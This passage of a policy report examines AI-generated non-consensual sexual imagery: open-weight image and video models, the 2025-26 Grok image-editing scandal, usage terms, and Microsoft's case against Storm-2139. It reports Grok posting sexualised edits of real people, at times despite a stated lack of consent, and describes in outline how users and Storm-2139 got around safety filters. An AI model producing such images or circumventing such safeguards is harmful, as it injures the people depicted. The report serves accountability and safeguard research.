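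For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) spent 41 days in early 2026 collecting posts from a section of 4chan where some people request sexual images of a person and others make them. They identified 24,105 such images and videos, mostly with detection software. People who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of that increase comes from the choice of site, since a marketplace that earlier researchers studied accepted only celebrity targets. The program that sorted celebrities from others was also only 88% accurate in a test. But ordinary people are clearly common targets now. Software attributed 42.4% of the wholly synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family, more than three years after that family's first release.

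### What Stability AI could not take back

By November 2022 Stability AI had changed its approach and filtered adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reports Mostaque's explanation that the company had to stop people generating children or pornography, one or the other, because allowing both was a recipe for disaster. Users accused the company of censorship. According to The Decoder, Mostaque also said that it is difficult to remove something from a trained model and much easier to add it. OpenAI had filtered DALL-E 2's data for the same reason.

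Kamachee and colleagues later compared the versions on Civitai. Three searches for sexual content returned 128 results for version 2, at least 179,345 for version 1, and more than 300,000 for SDXL, a version from July 2023. Stability AI appears to have resumed training on sexual material for SDXL.

Version 2 was also unpopular for purposes other than sexual images, which complicates the contrast with version 1. It was worse at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. Civitai had 37,075 sexual models built on version 1, about one for every two ordinary models, and 186 built on version 2, or one for every five. Version 2 therefore had about 80 times fewer ordinary models and about 200 times fewer sexual ones. Filtering plausibly explains why the difference was larger for sexual models. It may also explain some of the general unpopularity, since at least one user wrote that people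 had abandoned version 2 because it could not produce sexual content.

Stable Diffusion 2 did not affect the copies of version 1 that people already had. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that an open release has no "undo" function. A developer cannot make anyone install a safer version, and people who misuse the model have good reason not to. The organisation behind LAION-5B published a cleaned dataset in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the old one.

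Closed models' lead over open-weight models offers less protection against sexual images made without consent than it does in computer security. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* cites an estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind. Companies may be able to use that time to find and repair flaws in their software, but a person whose photograph is online has no comparable flaw to fix. Models from 2022 or 2023 are also still good enough to make these images.

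### Ten video models in 2025

Kamachee and colleagues investigated whether the same thing was happening with video. They searched Hugging Face for every general-purpose video generator from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. They grouped each developer's related versions together, which gave ten families, including Wan 2.x from the Chinese company Alibaba. They then checked more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups for places where they could count sexual and ordinary results separately. Most did not allow this, so they settled on six Reddit forums (three sexual, three general), Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models.

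For each family, they calculated its share of the sexual results and its share of the ordinary ones. If the first share is larger, the family is more prominent in sexual content than in ordinary content. The table gives both shares, and their ratio in brackets, for the four families they single out.

| Model family | Search results on Reddit: sexual / ordinary | Models on Civitai and the archive: sexual / ordinary | Videos on Civitai: sexual / ordinary |
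|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.1% / 15.8% (2.54) | 62.0% / 41.2% (1.50) | 94.1% / 90.6% (1.04) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% / 24.0% (1.90) | 7.8% / 8.8% (0.89) | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% / 8.7% (0.70) | 15.9% / 23.7% (0.67) | 4.9% / 3.3% (1.48) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 10.9% (0.04) | 5.9% / 2.5% (2.33) | 1.0% / 6.1% (0.17) |

Only Wan 2.x has a ratio above 1 on all three measures. Each of the others exceeds 1 on a single measure, and LTX-Video's figures are too inconsistent for a firm conclusion. Wan's ratio for videos on Civitai is barely above 1 because Wan accounted for nearly all the videos counted there, sexual or not. Search results are also a rough measure of use, because a request for help installing a model counts as much as a post showing its output, and a short name like "Wan" can match unrelated text.

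Sexual content is also an imperfect measure of abuse, because some of it shows invented characters or consenting adults. Kamachee and colleagues used it as a proxy because searching for abusive images would have been ethically and legally risky. They acknowledge that some sexual AI videos are cartoons, but they saw no sign that any of the ten families was used more for cartoons than for realistic material.

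The 4chan study provides a check on the proxy because it examined abusive videos directly. Cui and colleagues attributed 66.5% of them to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo, the next most common source. The proxy was therefore right about Wan but a poor guide to Stable Video Diffusion. That model had the largest share of sexual results on Reddit, but if the detection software is accurate, it made at most 7.3% of the videos on 4chan a few months later.

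Kamachee and colleagues conclude from this history that developers who train realistic video models without effective filtering, omit later safeguards and publish the weights "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm", and that distribution sites that fail to moderate such models amplify it. The ten developers had published little about safeguards. Only Alibaba's technical report mentioned filtering sexual material from the training data, in one sentence. The developers of another model, CogVideoX, said by email that they had done some filtering. None of the ten reported a staged release or any test of how the model behaved after retraining. The researchers wrote to all ten and got one brief reply. They read only English documents, so they may have missed some safeguards.

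### Whether the precedent made the harm foreseeable

The figures that Kamachee and colleagues cite for the harm's growth measure different things. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These are reports rather than images, and some concern things like grooming guides. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 26,362% more realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024, or about 265 times as many, which suggests a very low starting number. ActiveFence, an online safety company, estimated that the number of discussion threads about making intimate images of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. Another company, Graphika, counted more than 24 million visitors in September 2023 to the websites of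 34 services that make such images.

None of these figures shows how much open-weight models contributed, and better detection could account for part of the increase in reports and discoveries. Still, they leave little doubt that the problem grew. The figures from 2022 to 2024 describe what had already happened with still images when Alibaba published its video model Wan in 2025.

Developers could foresee this kind of misuse by then. In 2022 Casper and colleagues had asked what would happen when companies released video generators and others copied them. Stephen Casper is an author of both papers, so the later one is not an independent assessment of the earlier warning, but the warning was public. Five of the ten video models had licences that prohibited intimate images made without consent, so their developers had identified the harm themselves. OpenAI launched its hosted video model Sora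 2 by invitation in September 2025 and restricted uploads of pictures that showed realistic people.

Abusers of image models had often relied on an add-on trained to imitate one particular person, but many video models can animate a single photograph directly. This may be why Wan's share on 4chan was higher for videos of ordinary people (70.7%) than for videos of celebrities (61.0%). A developer could have foreseen this misuse without a precedent, because a product that animates photographs will accept a photograph of anyone.

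The scale of the misuse was harder to predict. Running a video model at home took about three times as much graphics memory as running an image model, which prevented many people from doing it, and videos made up only 34% of the material that Cui and colleagues collected. A developer also could not know that abusers would prefer its model to others. But developers don't need an exact forecast to choose safeguards for an irreversible release. Alibaba could have expected thousands of victims from the evidence of the previous three years, even if it could not have estimated the number more precisely.

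The weaker part of the claim is that the harm was "mitigatable". Alibaba reported filtering all of Wan's training data for sexual content, but people retrained the model to produce it anyway. The company did not describe the filter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filtering was careless or whether even a good filter would have failed. The history of Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggests that filtering helps, but few people wanted that model, while Wan was very popular.

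### The case for open release

Defenders of open release point to benefits that a hosted service cannot easily match. NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, says that open release lets groups with little money take part in AI research, reduces a few large companies' control over the market, and lets users keep their data to themselves. A reader who replied to Casper and colleagues wrote that many amateur artists cannot afford paid tools or want to customise their own. The reader thought legislation and law enforcement should deal with abuse, without "strangling the technology in the crib".

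Seger and colleagues accept that open software has done much good, but argue that developers of very capable models can get some of the same benefits with less risk, through methods such as staged release or special access for researchers and auditors. These alternatives help a university laboratory more than an artist who wants to alter a model at home.

Another defence is that releasing a model adds little marginal risk, because people faked nude photographs in Photoshop long before 2022 and have since had other open models to choose from. The comparison with Photoshop is weak. As the Taipei Times noted, Stable Diffusion was free and took much less skill, so people who could never have made a convincing fake by hand could now make one. The argument from other open models is stronger, but whether it succeeds depends on how much small obstacles deter people.

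Defenders can also blame the people who retrain a model for abuse, since they make a deliberate choice that the developer did not. Most of the specialised models are other people's modifications. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of them against 18 base models, using an AI system to rate the harmfulness of the images from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched their advertised purpose, the modified models averaged 3.42 and the base models 3.07. The difference is modest, so the base models could already produce images that were nearly as harmful on average. But the test covered many kinds of harmful content and did not single out images of real people. It supports shared responsibility more than blaming either side alone.

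Filtering also has a drawback. Kamachee and colleagues concede that making consensual sexual images requires the same or very similar abilities as making abusive ones, and that some countries probably protect consensual images as free speech. They argue that developers could publish powerful open-weight models with better safeguards, and they do not want to ban these models.

### Whether friction reduces the harm

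Friction means anything that makes misuse slower or harder, but not impossible. Kamachee and colleagues cite research on online piracy, in which removing links to pirated content from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14%. They expect friction to have a similar effect on sexual images made without consent, because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little skill. The comparison is imperfect, because a person who cannot find a pirated film can buy it, but there is no lawful substitute for sexual images of a classmate. Some would-be abusers might give up, and others might keep looking.

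In May 2025 the distribution site Civitai, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, banned models that imitate real people. The news site 404 Media called this a major blow to the trade, but users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Some stayed up there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern after Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, many models from Civitai appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. Civitai itself had almost as many new models of the prohibited or restricted kinds in May (446) as in April (451). Across the eight sites, about 12% of the models remained available after their original site banned them. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the sexual models that 4chan users shared through one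 such archive had been deleted from the original site at least once, but people could still download them.

These findings show that deletion rarely destroys a model. They do not measure how many people stopped looking once a model disappeared from the best-known site, which is the effect that matters for friction. The argument about unskilled teenagers also seems to have a limit, because people on 4chan who cannot operate a model can ask someone who can. The most active producer there made 780 items in 41 days. A few skilled people can therefore remove much of the friction for everyone else, as the apps do for a fee.

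### Open-weight safeguards in 2026

Hosted image services now have safeguards around their models. OpenAI uses classifiers to refuse some requests before they reach its 2026 image generator, and a second system to check what users upload and what the generator produces. Hosting a model does not by itself prevent misuse, as the mass misuse of Grok's image editing around the start of 2026 showed.

In 2026, *Beyond the Binary* found that practices varied greatly between developers of open-weight models, with no widely adopted standard for deciding when or how to publish an advanced model's weights. The obvious precaution for the ten video models would have been to retrain each one for harm and then test it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

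Kamachee and colleagues describe an experimental unlearning method that kept image models from relearning to make sexual content for up to 2,500 steps of retraining, while still letting them learn from harmless pictures. Someone determined could retrain a model for longer, and most current unlearning methods fail after fewer steps. Researchers have also done much less of this work on video models.

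Distribution sites can act without waiting for such methods. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for a few terms that people often use as code for abusive material, and found more than 29,000 models. A suggestive name does not prove what a model does, so the count only roughly indicates how many models need checking. Because copies survive deletion, Cui and colleagues recommend that the sites focus on stopping harmful models before publication.

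## Grok's image editing, 2025 and 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Around the start of 2026, people on X asked it to undress or sexualise people in photographs, mostly women, and it posted the results publicly. The images numbered in the millions. Unlike Stability AI, xAI ran its own model. It could filter requests, check images, ban users or switch the feature off, and it did little of this until governments began to threaten it. (xAI has since become a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence.)

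### How people used Grok

xAI built Grok into X in December 2024. By the time of the scandal, anyone on X could call on it by tagging its account in a post, and the answer appeared in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain why this mattered. Making a fake sexual image of a real person used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and distributing it somewhere else. On X the photograph was often already there, and Grok's reply published the new image automatically. A user could do everything with one short reply under a woman's post, where she and her followers would see the result.

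*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that simple requests were enough, so users did not need to jailbreak Grok. Many users asked for bikinis or transparent clothing, and others asked for sexual poses or for blood and bruises.

xAI opened image generation and editing to all X users in December 2025, and such requests increased during the month. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed, about 14 times as many. Musk's post probably contributed, but newspapers also began to cover the trend in those days, so it may not explain the whole increase.

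### How many images, and of whom

The New York Times and two non-profits, AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, each used AI models to sort a large number of Grok's images. The three groups covered slightly different dates and counted different things. The first AI Forensics figures come from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026).

| Who counted | Dates | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
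|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexual poses, revealing clothing or suggestive fluids, for anyone depicted | 65%, or about 3 million over 11 days |

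None of these definitions depends on whether the person shown consented. Musk's own bikini picture would have met the broadest one, so 3 million is too high as a count of abusive images on X. But the figures exclude images that people made privately in Grok's separate app or on its website, where much more explicit material was available.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000 over 11 days. Because the sample contained so few of these images, sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

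Conger and colleagues compare these numbers with those for Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. By the Times's lower estimate, Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, though videos take more work to make than still images.

The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from about 8,500 users. Of the replies that called on Grok for any purpose, 97.5% were to somebody else's post. Software classified 83% of the people requesting images as men, though only 30% of them had a profile picture showing a face. Recognisable public figures appeared in 6% of the images, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

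### What xAI could have known

Apps that undress people in photographs had existed since around 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. X had already dealt with AI-generated sexual images in January 2024, when explicit fakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread there from 4chan and the messaging app Telegram. One post had more than 47 million views before X removed it. The people who made the images had apparently used Microsoft's image generator, Designer, after discussing how to get past its filters. Microsoft changed Designer to block the method. X blocked searches for Swift's name for two days and said it would suspend the accounts responsible.

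xAI also had more specific warnings from the use of Grok's own features. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that people on X were getting Grok to strip women in photographs down to bikinis or lingerie. In August, xAI launched a "spicy" mode for adult content, and The Verge reported that the mode had produced explicit videos of Taylor Swift from a prompt that did not ask for nudity. Four months later, xAI gave image editing to everyone on X.

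The companies had also acknowledged the risk in writing. AI Forensics points out that X named generative AI as a significant source of illegal content in its risk assessment under European law, though X did not mention Grok there. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, which lists child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent among the risks signatories should identify.

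xAI therefore had every reason to expect this kind of misuse. The method hardly needed predicting, since people simply asked, and had been doing so publicly for months. Only the scale was still uncertain. xAI could not have calculated in advance that Grok would post 4.4 million images in nine days, but it knew that the feature was free and that hundreds of millions of people used X. It also knew that each successful request would be visible to others who might copy it, as had happened with Tay on the same network, then called Twitter.

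AI Forensics argues that because users did not have to circumvent any safeguards, xAI "cannot claim lack of foreseeability". This is convincing for the kind and method of misuse, but the fact that plain requests worked does not prove that anyone expected millions of them. xAI did not need to predict that number to find the problem, because a tester could have tagged Grok under a photograph, asked for a bikini and seen the result within a minute. The case is therefore a much better test of a developer's willingness to act on what it already knows than of its ability to foresee misuse.

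Two American states allege that xAI was unwilling to prevent misuse of Grok. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's claim that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" meant to win users for a product that lagged behind its rivals. Virginia cites xAI's published instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent" and not to assume that words such as "teenage" necessarily meant a person was under age. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate red-teaming before release, adequate filtering of requests and images, and independent evaluation (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). No court has yet ruled on these claims. The published instructions are the strongest evidence for them, because they show that somebody at xAI had considered ambiguous references to age and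 told the model to be lenient.

### The restrictions of January 2026

On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, a form of access gating. The price deters casual users, and eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* notes that subscribers have given X their personal and credit card details, so the company can identify anyone who misuses the tool. But X cannot tell from a payment how a subscriber intends to use an image.

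The number of images fell significantly. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all afterwards. If those users carried on as before, the total would have dropped by 78%. Lawmakers and victims nevertheless called the measure "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). The second complaint is harder to defend than the first, because charging for a feature does reduce its use. But it also means that the company earns money from the people who continue to abuse the feature, and Virginia said the change "simply made that generation profitable".

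Despite the paywall, X's "Edit image" button still worked for everyone, and Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone app generated pictures for people without a subscription.

On 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the images that AI Forensics sampled from Grok's account showed people in minimal clothing, compared with about half in late December. A paywall reduces the number of images but would not obviously change their content this much, so X had probably tightened its filters before announcing it.

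On 14 January 2026, xAI announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes the restrictions as a response to the global backlash. In the following week, Conger and colleagues found that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

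X also promised to "geoblock" the creation of images of people in bikinis or underwear by all users of Grok and X wherever such images are illegal, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. There is no good measurement of what this achieved. The limit depends on where the user is, not where the person in the photograph lives, so it does not protect a woman in a country that bans such images from a stranger in a country that allows them.

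In March xAI also put image generation on the app and website behind a subscription.

### What still got through

On 20 January AI Forensics reported that people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals. Most of the 2,000 conversations it analysed contained nudity or sexual activity. It did not explain in its brief how it chose the conversations, so they are poor evidence of how common such requests were.

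Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok's limits with dozens of prompts, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that Grok sometimes complied even when a reporter had said that the person in the picture did not consent. Refusing such a request doesn't require guessing the user's intentions, because the user has already said that the person doesn't consent.

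Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, carried out the largest study of what happened on X after the restrictions. X refused their request for data through its official channel for researchers, so they used ten of their own accounts to collect about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model picked out 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

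The 3% figure is not comparable with the 41% to 65% of early January, because the January figures include any image that looked sexual, while the Delft team also required an explicit request. The team says it cannot tell whether abuse went up or down. The 3% is also not the rate at which attempts succeeded, because the researchers analysed only conversations that ended in an image and left out refusals. A rougher comparison suggests that people were making far fewer images of any kind. At least a quarter of the posts that mentioned Grok in late December asked for an image, whereas Grok produced one in only about 2.5% of the conversations that the Delft team collected.

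Many of the successful requests asked for changes to clothing, fabric or pose that might look harmless on their own. A filter that looks for explicit words will miss these requests. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation, the original photograph and the finished image before Grok posts it.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine of those users accounted for 20.3% of the cases, or about 34 each. Because X had restricted the feature to subscribers, it presumably had payment details for all nine. The main advantage of requiring payment over other ways of restricting access is that it identifies misusers, but this achieves little if the company doesn't act on repeated public abuse.

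By June the safeguards seemed to be working better. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarises a Wired investigation that still found sexual fakes of celebrities on Grok's site. But researchers told Wired that the filters introduced since January appeared to have reduced the number of images undressing real people, and Reddit users were complaining about tighter moderation. People who wanted graphic material often had to describe it indirectly to get past the filters, which had not been necessary in January. This improvement makes it harder to argue that xAI could not have had working filters from the start.

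### xAI's defence

xAI's first explanation was that there had been an isolated lapse in its safeguards, which it was urgently fixing. It answered many journalists with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". Musk warned on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January Musk denied knowing of any "naked underage images" from Grok. That denial was narrower than the accusation. Bouchaud had picked out 30 images of young women and girls in minimal clothing, and most of those showed bikinis or transparent clothes.

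The company gave a fuller defence in November 2026, which Silverman quotes. It called sexual content involving minors abhorrent and blamed users who had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had acted promptly when they found ways to misuse the tool. Classifiers now screen every prompt and image, and the company closes offenders' accounts and reports them to the police. In July it had already sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

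The users do bear responsibility, and some committed crimes. The description of their methods fits the spring and summer better than early January, when a plain request was enough. "Promptly" is also generous, because X restricted the feature nine days after the surge began but eight months after the first press reports. Nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had identified were still public on X at least a week later. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which X quickly removed images that researchers had reported for breach of copyright, but removed none of those reported as nudity without consent within three weeks.

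Oregon also cites reports of suspected child exploitation made to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Reports from xAI and X rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. These reports cover all of X, and the increase may partly reflect more diligent reporting, so the figures are not enough to determine how much of it came from Grok.

### Governments and courts

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after X had added safeguards, and Indonesia restored access on 1 February. The Philippines blocked Grok for only five days, until xAI promised to remove certain tools. The governments acted quickly and won concessions, but they lifted the blocks before anyone had measured how well the new safeguards worked.

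Investigations in Europe have been slower. French prosecutors took up the matter on 2 January and searched X's Paris offices a month later. They summoned Musk to a hearing in April, but he did not attend. The British communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation on 12 January and published an update on it in October. The Irish police had 244 investigations open by March, about half of which involved child sexual abuse material. Outside Europe, Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

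The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. AI Forensics noted at the time that the act covered Grok on X but not Grok's own app and website. X's first restrictions also left out the app and website, and AI Forensics warned that pressure on X alone would leave the harmful features available elsewhere.

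In the United States, people depicted in the images sued first. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York on 15 January, and three teenagers from Tennessee sued in California in March. *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images* (Mullick, 2026) reports that a Wyoming woman joined a lawsuit in August, saying that Grok had generated thousands of abusive images from a photograph of her as a child. The city of Baltimore sued in March, and Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November.

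The two states are using consumer protection law. They accuse the companies of misleading the public about their safeguards. They say the January announcement, for example, was deceptive because people could still make the images in the app and on the website. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, along with the profits. Because this approach depends largely on what the companies told customers, the states may not have to settle which harms a developer should have foreseen.

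In early December 2026, a European ban on AI tools for undressing people in images took effect while the Commission was still investigating X. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service, and X had identified generative AI as a risk before it gave every user the editing tool.

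## Usage terms and legal responsibility

In November 2026, xAI defended itself by pointing out that the people who abused Grok had broken its terms of service. Any large developer could say the same, because they all forbid the obvious kinds of misuse. But these terms may not protect a developer in court, because a company can be legally responsible for harm it should have foreseen, even when someone else caused it deliberately. Courts have so far decided very little about how this applies to AI.

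### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its services for violence, weapons, harassment, fraud, malicious hacking, election interference, cheating at school and gambling for real money, among other things. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed of the three. ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

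| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made without consent | Bans them | Bans them and tools for making them | Bans them |
| Other sexually explicit content | No general ban for adults | Bans it | Bans it, for example when the purpose is pornography |
| Getting around safeguards | Bans it, along with uninvited safety testing | Bans it without prior authorisation | Bans it |
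| Exceptions | Case by case, for approved partners | Some government contracts; adjusted safeguards for vetted users | Possible for education, documentary, science, art or a large public benefit |

Some of these rules depend on facts that a conversation does not reveal. Under Anthropic's policy, a user may look for weaknesses in a computer network with its owner's permission but not without it. The biology rule is stricter and forbids modifying or designing biological agents to change how well they spread. It has no exception for legitimate research, although Anthropic may adjust its safeguards for vetted life scientists. Read literally, the rule could cover the chikungunya grant application regardless of what the applicants intended.

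Developers also rewrite their terms as they learn how people use their systems. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts, a rule that fits its early worry about influence operations. It then also reviewed customers' applications before they could launch. It stopped making customers wait for approval in October 2022, and on 9 November it dropped the requirement to register applications and relied on monitoring instead. Three weeks later it launched ChatGPT. Review before launch can prevent some misuse, while monitoring mostly finds misuse that has already begun. However, no company could have reviewed the plans of each ChatGPT user.

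Anthropic's *Usage policy update* describes a September 2025 revision that added detailed rules on hacking, partly because of misuse the company had reported. In the current policy, Anthropic promises further changes as it learns about "unanticipated risks".

### Licences for open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can put similar rules in a behavioural-use licence, which lets people use the model for anything except a list of forbidden purposes. For example, Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids people to use a set of medical models for dangerous, illegal or malicious activities, or to let others do so. The policy also covers altered versions of the models, which it calls "Model Derivatives". Stable Diffusion's original licence also applied its restrictions to modified versions.

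Under a licence with usage terms, the developer allows people to copy and use the model as long as they keep to the rules, and can treat anyone who breaks them as using it without permission. It is unclear how well this would hold up in court, partly because lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights. The developer would also have to discover the breach and identify the person responsible, which is rarely possible with private copies.

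Many open-weight models have no such rules because their developers use standard software licences, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, that do not restrict what people use the software for. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, does not recognise licences that restrict use. A developer who wants its recognition therefore has to give up the contractual right to object to misuse.

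### What developers do with their terms

Usage terms list what a company will not accept, which may be enough to deter people who would rather not break a rule. They also give the company a stated reason to monitor conversations and a right to close an account without proving a crime. OpenAI closed the AkiraBot spammers' account on this basis.

Anthropic may warn users, slow down or limit their service, suspend them or close their accounts. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, Google can respond to repeated violations by removing a user's access to its AI products or restricting the whole Google account. Restricting the whole account is a heavier penalty than removing access to a chatbot, since the account may also hold years of email. Google and OpenAI both let users appeal.

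Anthropic's classifiers may block an answer in real time, but under its policy a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". For example, a virologist can trigger a classifier without breaking any rule. Classifiers can also miss violations, such as a romance scam that breaks several rules.

A company can sue someone who breaks its terms, as xAI did in July 2026. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, and serious misusers may never have done so.

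### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, which sold access to several companies' AI services. One of these was Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which lets businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft filed the case on 19 December 2024 against ten people it could not yet name.

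Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, providers and users. The group relied on login keys that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed on public websites. (A key identifies a paying customer's software, much as a password identifies a person.) The creators wrote tools that used the stolen keys and got around the safety filters. The providers sold access, often at several levels of service and price, with instructions for making forbidden images. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). An email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one service had more than 3,500 users, but nobody seems to have confirmed that number.

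Microsoft already had most of the safeguards available to a hosted service. It restricted access to customers who met its criteria. Classifiers checked prompts and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and another system rewrote prompts to make them safer, partly because of the risk of depicting public figures. Microsoft also monitored accounts for repeated violations. The weak point was that vetting a business does not screen a thief who later uses that business's key.

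The company's terms prohibited nearly everything the group did. Its customer agreement forbids working around technical limits or renting the service to others, and its code of conduct forbids sexually explicit content. Yet none of Microsoft's seven claims is for breach of contract, presumably because the defendants had broken in with other people's keys instead of signing up themselves. Microsoft relied on these laws:

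| Law | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendants used its computers without authorisation |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (two claims) | They got around locks on copyrighted software, and supplied others with tools for doing so |
| Lanham Act, on trademarks | Their images carried hidden data naming Microsoft as the source |
| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act | They ran a continuing criminal enterprise based on fraud |
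| Virginia law on trespass to property | They interfered with Microsoft's computers |
| Virginia law on interference with contracts | They used up credit that Microsoft's customers had paid for |

Microsoft's service labels its images as AI-made so that people can trace them. In its trademark claim, the company argued that this label on an abusive image could make people think Microsoft had approved the image.

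The terms still helped Microsoft show which uses it had allowed and what it had done to prevent others. But not every claim depended on them. Three of the defendants had apparently made no forbidden images, and Microsoft accused them only of unauthorized access.

For the copyright claims, Microsoft could ask for $200 to $2,500 per violation instead of proving its actual losses. It alleged at least 2,500 violations under each of the two claims, which comes to $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim. Collecting the money would be difficult, since the defendants appear to live in several countries, including Iran and Vietnam.

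The court quickly issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the scheme. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the judge as Michael Nachmanoff, of the federal court in eastern Virginia. In January 2025, after the court unsealed the complaint, Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft had also revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards.

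Members of the group began to blame one another, and some sent Microsoft's lawyers information about the others. Some also published the lawyers' personal details. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and said it was preparing to refer members of the group to the police in several countries.

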